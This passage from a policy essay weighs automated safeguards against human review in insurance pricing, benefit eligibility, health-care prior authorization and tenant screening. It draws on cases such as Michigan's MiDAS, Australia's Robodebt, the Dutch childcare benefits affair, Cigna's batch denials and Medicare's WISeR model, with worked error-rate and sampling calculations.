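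Colorado has gone further, at least in law. Its Senate Bill 21-169, signed in July 2021, prohibits insurers from using external consumer data, and algorithms that rely on them, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other traits (Carlton Fields' *Insurers Need to Do Their Homework* lists them). External data include credit scores, shopping habits and recordings of how someone drives.

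The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires life, car and health insurers to have an up-to-date inventory of their data and models, checks for drift, board oversight, and an annual report in which an officer attests to compliance. Insurers remain responsible for models they buy from others. After an adverse decision, an insurer's complaints process must give people the information they need "to take meaningful action". This could help a driver whose record includes someone else's accident, but the regulation does not require a human reviewer to reconsider the price of car or life insurance.

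The regulation also requires insurers to test their results for racial discrimination using methods the regulator will prescribe. The regulator had still not adopted those methods in June 2026, when it reissued a bulletin that lets insurers leave the tests out of their annual reports, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Nearly five years after the law passed, insurers had to document how they managed their models but had no common standard for judging whether their prices were fair.

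### Laws on personalised prices

Several American states and cities have passed laws on using personal data to set prices, a practice often called surveillance pricing. The table draws on Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* for the states and on Smalley for New York City.

| Law | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Sellers must disclose personalised algorithmic prices | In force since 10 November 2025 |
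| Maryland, Protection from Predatory Pricing Act | Large food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to charge an individual more for food that is exempt from sales tax | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-130 | A general ban for retailers and delivery services; a notice for many other online sellers | Applies from 1 July 2027 |
| New Jersey, Fair Price Protection Act | A ban for groceries and household goods | Applies from 1 August 2027 |
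| New York, One Fair Price Act | A broader ban that would replace the disclosure act | Passed in June 2026; still unsigned in mid-November |
| New York City | A ban for retailers and other businesses, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Passed on 12 November 2026; not in effect the next day |

These laws generally allow certain discounts and loyalty schemes. Seattle's mayor also signed a ban in October 2026. California's AB 325, in force since January, instead deals with software that uses competitors' data to influence prices.

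New York's disclosure must read "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny* explains that the state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation without proving that anyone was harmed. But a shopper cannot tell from the notice which data the seller used or whether she is paying more than other people. Although the notice may encourage her to shop elsewhere, it gives her little to put in a complaint. Connecticut's notice will be more useful because it must state that personal data increased the price.

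Even the laws in force leave large gaps. If Instacart assigned its test prices at random, New York's disclosure act would probably not have required a notice, because the prices would not have depended on personal data. Maryland's legislators dropped a provision about using personal data to charge a "group of consumers" more, so a shop might argue that it can use such data to raise prices for a small group. New York's act also exempts insurers and federally regulated financial institutions, and the One Fair Price Act has exceptions for certain insurance activities and for prices based on creditworthiness. People who think an insurer or lender has overcharged them will mostly have to rely on insurance, credit and discrimination law.

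The federal government has no general ban on using personal data to set prices. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy under which failing to tell customers how personal data affect a price could be illegal. In October it ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to answer questions about their practices. The governor of New York has until 31 December to decide on the One Fair Price Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

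### Comparing software with review of rules and complaints

Nobody could realistically review every quote, so it makes more sense to compare how well software protects customers with how well they are protected by a team that periodically reviews the formula and staff who answer complaints. If an insurer uses a model like Claude to judge each applicant, however, Anthropic's terms probably require human review of each price in advance.

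Automated tests may well protect people from faults in the formula better than the human team does. Suppose a coding error overcharges 3,000 customers by $8 a month. If people review the formula once a year, they find the error after six months on average, when customers have lost $144,000. A weekly test with paired profiles would find it within seven days if the profiles cover the affected customers, who would lose at most about $5,600. The insurer could show equivalent protection by planting faults in a copy of the system and comparing how many each method finds and how quickly. It would still need people to choose the tolerance and decide which inputs are fair.

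Mistakes in a customer's own record are harder to find. Paired profiles use invented drivers with clean data, so they cannot show when a real driver is paying for someone else's accident. Suppose 5,000 of the insurer's 500,000 customers have such an error, and 4% of them notice and complain. Even if staff resolve every complaint correctly, only 200 people benefit. If the insurer shows all customers the facts behind their price before renewal and lets them correct mistakes online, perhaps 20% of those affected would respond, and 1,000 would benefit. The insurer could measure the real figures by checking a random sample of policies against the original records. Software could beat the human baseline here too, if it handles disputed facts as well as staff do.

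These measures do not provide a hearing for someone whose data are accurate but whose price is harsh. Suppose an insurer charges more for driving at night because night drivers have more accidents on average. A nurse who works night shifts drives home on empty, well-lit roads. Her data are correct and the formula applies equally to all night drivers, so neither a paired audit nor a corrected record would help her. A person who listened to her might agree that she deserves a lower price.

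However, an ordinary complaint may not help either. Where the insurer has to charge its filed rates, an employee usually can't reduce the premium, even if the customer's argument is convincing. If employees could, customers who argue well might pay less than others with the same risk. The insurer could instead write exceptions into the formula it files and let a qualified person decide who meets them. If many night-shift workers applied, that would be a reason to change the formula for all of them.

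A customer can in principle go to another company, so the lack of a hearing is less serious than for someone who depends on a single public agency. But people do not always compare prices. Fossett, Luca and colleagues found large differences between Uber and Lyft fares for identical trips in New York City, yet people who opened one app opened the other on the same day only 16.1% of the time. Comparison is more common in Italian insurance, where 54% of people who took out car or motorbike cover in 2022 consulted a comparison website. But the 2021 study behind *Testing software for non-discrimination* found that profiles labelled as risky received fewer quotes. The drivers most likely to need a better offer therefore had fewer to choose from, and the missing quotes were not shown to them as refusals.

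## Eligibility for benefits, health cover and housing

Wrong decisions about benefits tend to do more harm than wrong insurance prices, because a driver who dislikes a quote can try another insurer, while someone whose unemployment benefit stops cannot claim it from another agency. Governments in the United States, Australia and the Netherlands have made wrong benefit decisions on a large scale. Human reviewers would probably have prevented fewer of these mistakes than one might expect.

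### Fraud findings in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect and penalise suspected unemployment benefit fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). When the state re-examined some of the cases the software had decided alone, it found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* traces part of the problem to a data import fault, which often led the system to accuse people on the basis of incomplete information.

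Staff had some involvement in about 28,000 other cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had rechecked 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. Because cases were not randomly assigned and staff may have handled a different mix, this does not prove that staff halved the error rate.

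| Reason for the reversal | Share | Approximate cases | What could have prevented the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | 4,950 | A fixed rule against finding fraud without weekly wages |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | 1,030 | Contacting the claimant before the decision |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 | Running the case again when a document arrives |
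| There was no overpayment | 5% | 345 | A fixed rule that fraud requires an overpayment |
| The state's hearing system returned the case | 0.5% | 35 | Unclear, because the agency gives no cause |

Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Her wages average $500 a week over the quarter, so averaging makes it appear that she was working while she claimed.

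Simple automated safeguards could have prevented about 85% of these errors. Only the 15% that depended on new information clearly needed someone to contact the claimant. Staff did not stop the averaging, presumably because it was the agency's normal practice. However, the agency reversed these cases unless the employer could provide weekly wages, so some of the people it cleared may have broken the rules, even though it lacked the evidence to accuse them.

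### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake with a whole year's income. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the government divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with the income that person had reported each fortnight. A student who earned A$13,000 in five months and claimed benefits for the other seven would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method was especially likely to misjudge students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

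Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices under Robodebt. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts was raised against more than 400,000 people. In 2023 the Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

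Staff were supposed to check the notices, but targets discouraged them from doing so properly. Even an employee with plenty of time could have confirmed that the division was correct and still sent out a notice for an unlawful debt. It would have been more useful to test the formula on a few hundred people whose fortnightly pay the department already knew.

Appeals to human tribunals exposed the error. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunals repeatedly struck down the use of averaging, yet the government continued it until November 2019. It reduced the averaged debts to zero the following year. Each successful appeal had helped only one person, because the formula stayed in use for everyone else. An agency could prevent this by having its software suspend a rule after tribunals have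 rejected it a few times, and keep it suspended until a senior official has examined it.

Officials took part throughout the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The tax authority's software ranked applications by risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that having a foreign nationality raised the score, and that officials received no explanation of why an application was high-risk. Without an explanation, officials could hardly detect and correct the bias, but the authority could have found it with an attribute test on nationality.

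Much of the harm came from a policy of reclaiming the whole allowance over small mistakes. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share might have to repay all €10,000. Officials ruined families even when they applied this policy correctly, and the highest administrative court accepted the policy until 2019. The affair affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Capping repayment at the actual overpayment would have protected these parents better than having another reviewer apply the same policy.

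### Software may approve, but a clinician must deny

Under a rule that has developed in American health insurance, software may approve a treatment without human involvement, but a qualified clinician must review any decision to deny a treatment as not medically necessary.

The rule applies to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's Original Medicare. Federal regulations require a physician or another professional with relevant expertise to review such a denial before the plan issues it. The plan must also consider the patient's medical history. In 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told plans that an algorithm could assist with these decisions but could not replace that individual assessment.

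California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional, not software, to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Maryland adopted similar restrictions in 2025. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial made on those grounds and exercise independent judgment.

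Other states' laws differ in how much influence they allow software. Nebraska's, in force since January 2026, bars denials based solely on AI, so a clinician who quickly agrees with a recommendation might satisfy it. A 2025 Texas law prohibits an automated system from making an adverse decision even partly, so such quick approval would be harder to square with that law.

The one-sided rule has the same rationale as Anthropic's exemption for wholly favourable decisions, since someone who gets what she asked for needs less protection. The rule also saves clinicians' time. If a plan receives 100,000 requests and software approves 85,000, clinicians have to read only 15,000. Mistaken approvals mostly cost the insurer, though an unnecessary operation can also harm a patient. The rule's main weakness is that it protects patients only if the clinician actually considers the case.

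### Denials in batches

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked claims against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for each diagnosis, and doctors signed denials in batches for those that did not match.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, but at five minutes each they would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for those two months. Cigna replied that the process did not involve AI and helped it pay doctors faster for common procedures. Although patients could still end up with the bill, Cigna said the process did not prevent anyone from getting care because it took place after treatment.

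The doctors can have added almost no protection, because no one can open and read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. The error rate after their review must have been close to the software's own. These figures do not show how many denials were wrong, because nobody re-examined a random sample. A list may be accurate for most routine tests.

A regulator could test this with planted errors, such as 200 claims in which the medical notes clearly justify an unusual treatment. Without such a test, an insurer can formally comply with the one-sided rule and still let software make its denials.

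### Medicare's WISeR model

Since January 2026, CMS has been testing the one-sided rule in Original Medicare, which had rarely required approval in advance. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model covers procedures such as spinal steroid injections and certain nerve stimulators. It operates in six states with about 6.4 million people in Original Medicare (Terzo, 2026, *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*). In each state, a private technology company reviews the requests.

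CMS wants automatic approvals wherever possible, but its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Companies should normally decide within three days. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as many times as necessary and discuss it with another physician.

*CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (Medicare Policy Initiative, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first, and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that had initially failed (22 of every 38). If they were checking the software's proposals before any refusal took effect, they protected many patients. But if a clinician had already confirmed each refusal, the first review was probably poor or doctors had sent incomplete files.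 The figures cover a short period in one state and are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

The companies also have a financial reason to refuse. They earn up to 20% of the savings, so a company could receive $400 if Medicare avoids paying $2,000. CMS reduces payments for poor performance. But EFF (2026), a digital rights group, obtained internal records through a lawsuit and found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, so the company would still receive at least $360.

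CMS does not pay a company for a refusal that is later overturned in a claims appeal. But a patient can bring such an appeal only after having the treatment, without knowing whether Medicare will pay for it. Someone who cannot take that risk may give up on the treatment, and the company may still earn its share. To discourage wrongful refusals, CMS also audits decisions and can remove inaccurate companies, and companies bear the cost of handling resubmissions. Even so, it would be safer to pay reviewers a fixed fee whatever the outcome.

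WISeR may not last much longer. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that a House committee approved a ban on funding it in June. The Senate declined in July to take up a repeal, and the temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December.

### A tenant with the right references

Housing decisions can have the same weakness. In 2021 a management company in Massachusetts refused to rent a flat to Mary Louis because of a low score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. Louis had a housing voucher that would have covered much of the rent, and she sent references showing that she had paid on time for 16 years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

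Louis became a lead plaintiff in a discrimination lawsuit. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million and agreed to restrict its scores for applicants with vouchers. A program could have treated the voucher as a reliable source of rent, and a person with authority could have read the references. Louis had neither protection. A later appeal might not have helped, because a landlord who has let the flat to someone else cannot easily take it back.

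### What successful appeals do not show

Agencies and insurers sometimes cite appeals as evidence that most of their decisions are correct, but appeals don't show how many unappealed decisions were wrong. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 100 people appeal and 80 win. The agency might put its error rate at 0.8% and a critic might put it at 80%, but nobody has examined the other 9,900 refusals. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.8%, if all of those were correct, to 99.8%, if all were wrong.

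Real appeals leave almost as much uncertainty about how many denials are wrong. According to figures cited in Terzo's article, Medicare Advantage plans issued 4.1 million denials in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed one in ten of these, and about four in five appeals succeeded. Successful appeals therefore account for about 8% of all denials, and the true share of wrongful denials could in principle be anywhere from 8% to 98%. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but people who are very ill or do not understand the notice may be less likely to.

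In Michigan, appeal results happened to reflect how often fraud findings were wrong. The state upheld only 8% of fraud findings on appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), and the later review found almost the same error rate. But the agency could not have known that the appeals were representative until it rechecked the cases. Its notices were also so poor that some people could not appeal in time.

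The agency with 10,000 refusals could instead choose 400 at random and have experts decide them again without seeing the first outcome. To hide the outcome, it would need to mix in some approved claims. If 40 of the 400 refusals are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) ≈ 0.029,

or about 3 percentage points. Between 700 and 1,300 of the 10,000 people were probably refused wrongly, and appeals helped only 80 of them.

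A sample of 400 is enough to reveal a serious problem but too small to show equivalent protection. Suppose the agency wants to replace its caseworkers with automated safeguards, and both leave 10% of refusals wrongful. To test a margin of 1 percentage point with the same power as in the lending example, it would need about 14,100 refusals in each arm. A 3-point margin would require only about 1,570 per arm, but it would allow 300 more wrongful refusals in every 10,000, which is a lot to accept for a benefit that pays for food.

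### Quality control in food assistance

Few lenders could afford to decide 28,000 cases again, but some public programmes already do similar work every year. The states and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) run a quality-control system for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps Americans on low incomes buy food. States review about 50,000 households' files a year to check payments, and the USDA reviews about half of them again, according to FOX 5 NY's *USDA*. The second review makes it harder for a state to hide its mistakes.

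USDA (2026) put the payment error rate for the 2025 fiscal year at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. The rate covers only households that received benefits. A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers households whose benefits a state denied, suspended or ended.

The latest final figure for that measure is 43.81%, for fiscal year 2024, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). States ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia. The national rate for 2025 appears to be about 38%, based on provisional state-reported data in NCDHHS's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2025).

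Wrongful refusals are a minority of these errors, which also include late or unclear notices and mistakes in procedure. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports an overall rate of 44.5% for 2023, with the decision itself inaccurate in 17% of cases. The 17% may slightly overstate wrongful refusals, because a household refused for the wrong reason could have been ineligible for another, but it is still more than three times the 5% assumed for the invented lender's software.

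The USDA could use this system to compare automated safeguards with caseworkers. It would have to add more denied cases, randomise which process handled them and contact households about facts missing from their files. The baseline should be caseworkers in a well-run state, because software could match those in a poorly run one and still refuse many people who qualify.

States currently have a stronger incentive to avoid payment errors than wrongful refusals. Under a recent law, a state with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay between 5% and 15% of its residents' benefits, in most cases from October 2027. Wrongful refusals do not count towards this charge. A state could therefore lower its payment error rate by refusing households with complicated incomes, because a household that receives nothing cannot add to it. If a state used this rate to tune its software, the software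 would learn to refuse those households too.

### Delay as a harm

For people who need a benefit or treatment, the delay from human review can be a worse problem than the expense of paying reviewers. In an April 2026 survey that Hanson describes, 16 hospitals in Washington State said that WISeR approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The contractor in New Jersey had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in February, and EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. The records Hanson examined do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care, but doctors told CMS about patients who waited in severe pain.

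Error rates do not measure the harm caused by delay. Suppose 10,000 eligible people claim a weekly benefit. Caseworkers take six weeks to decide and wrongly refuse 1% of them, while software decides immediately and wrongly refuses 2%. Each person refused goes without the benefit for 26 weeks before a new claim succeeds. The software wrongly refuses 100 more people, which adds 100 × 26 = 2,600 weeks without benefit. The caseworkers make the 9,900 people they approve wait a total of 9,900 × 6 = 59,400 weeks for money they eventually receive. The slower process does more harm if receiving a week's payment late is more than about 4% as harmful as never receiving it.

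Rather than accept the extra refusals, the agency could let software approve claims immediately and have caseworkers examine only the proposed refusals. Nearly all eligible people would then be paid at once, and caseworkers would have more time for the remaining claims. The one-sided rule makes even more sense for benefits than for health cover, because a mistaken approval in health cover can lead to an unnecessary operation.

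### Paying while the review continues

When a system proposes to end a benefit, the agency can keep paying until someone has reviewed the case. American Medicaid recipients already have this protection in some cases. Suppose a state proposes to end 1,000 households' benefits of $300 a month, 17% of the decisions are wrong, and a review takes one month. If the state keeps paying all of them during the review, it protects the 170 households that qualify and pays $249,000 to the 830 that do not, or about $1,465 for each household protected.

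Losing $300 may do more than $1,465 of harm to a family that then misses its rent, though probably not to every family. The state could reduce the cost by reviewing cases faster or by pausing only the terminations most likely to be wrong, such as those that depend on averaged wages. A pause also gives the agency a reason to review cases quickly, because the agency pays for delays, whereas in Michigan the claimants did. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that in December 2022 the unemployment agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of about 800,000 open fraud investigations. It is unknown how many of those claimants were eligible.

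A pause protects people only if it leads to a proper review. If nobody contacts the household or checks the data during the month, the same wrongful termination takes effect later. A pause doesn't help new applicants, who have no payment to continue. The agency could start interim payments for them when a decision is overdue and the application shows an urgent need, such as having no money for food.

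In health cover, software could approve a request automatically if the insurer misses its deadline. This is technically easy, and in late 2025 Innovaccer, WISeR's contractor in Ohio, told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Automatic approval would be reasonable for a low-risk injection but not for a procedure that could injure a patient who does not need it. If the insurer misses the deadline for such a procedure, the software should send the case to another clinician the same day. Similarly, a landlord could hold a flat for two days while an applicant such as Louis sends her references.

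Interim payments can also cause harm if the agency later demands them back. Dutch parents received childcare benefits as advances, and the policy of reclaiming the full amount over a small mistake left them with debts they could not pay. An agency that pays while it checks should tell people clearly what they might have to return, limit recovery to amounts they can afford, and write off the payments if its review takes too long.
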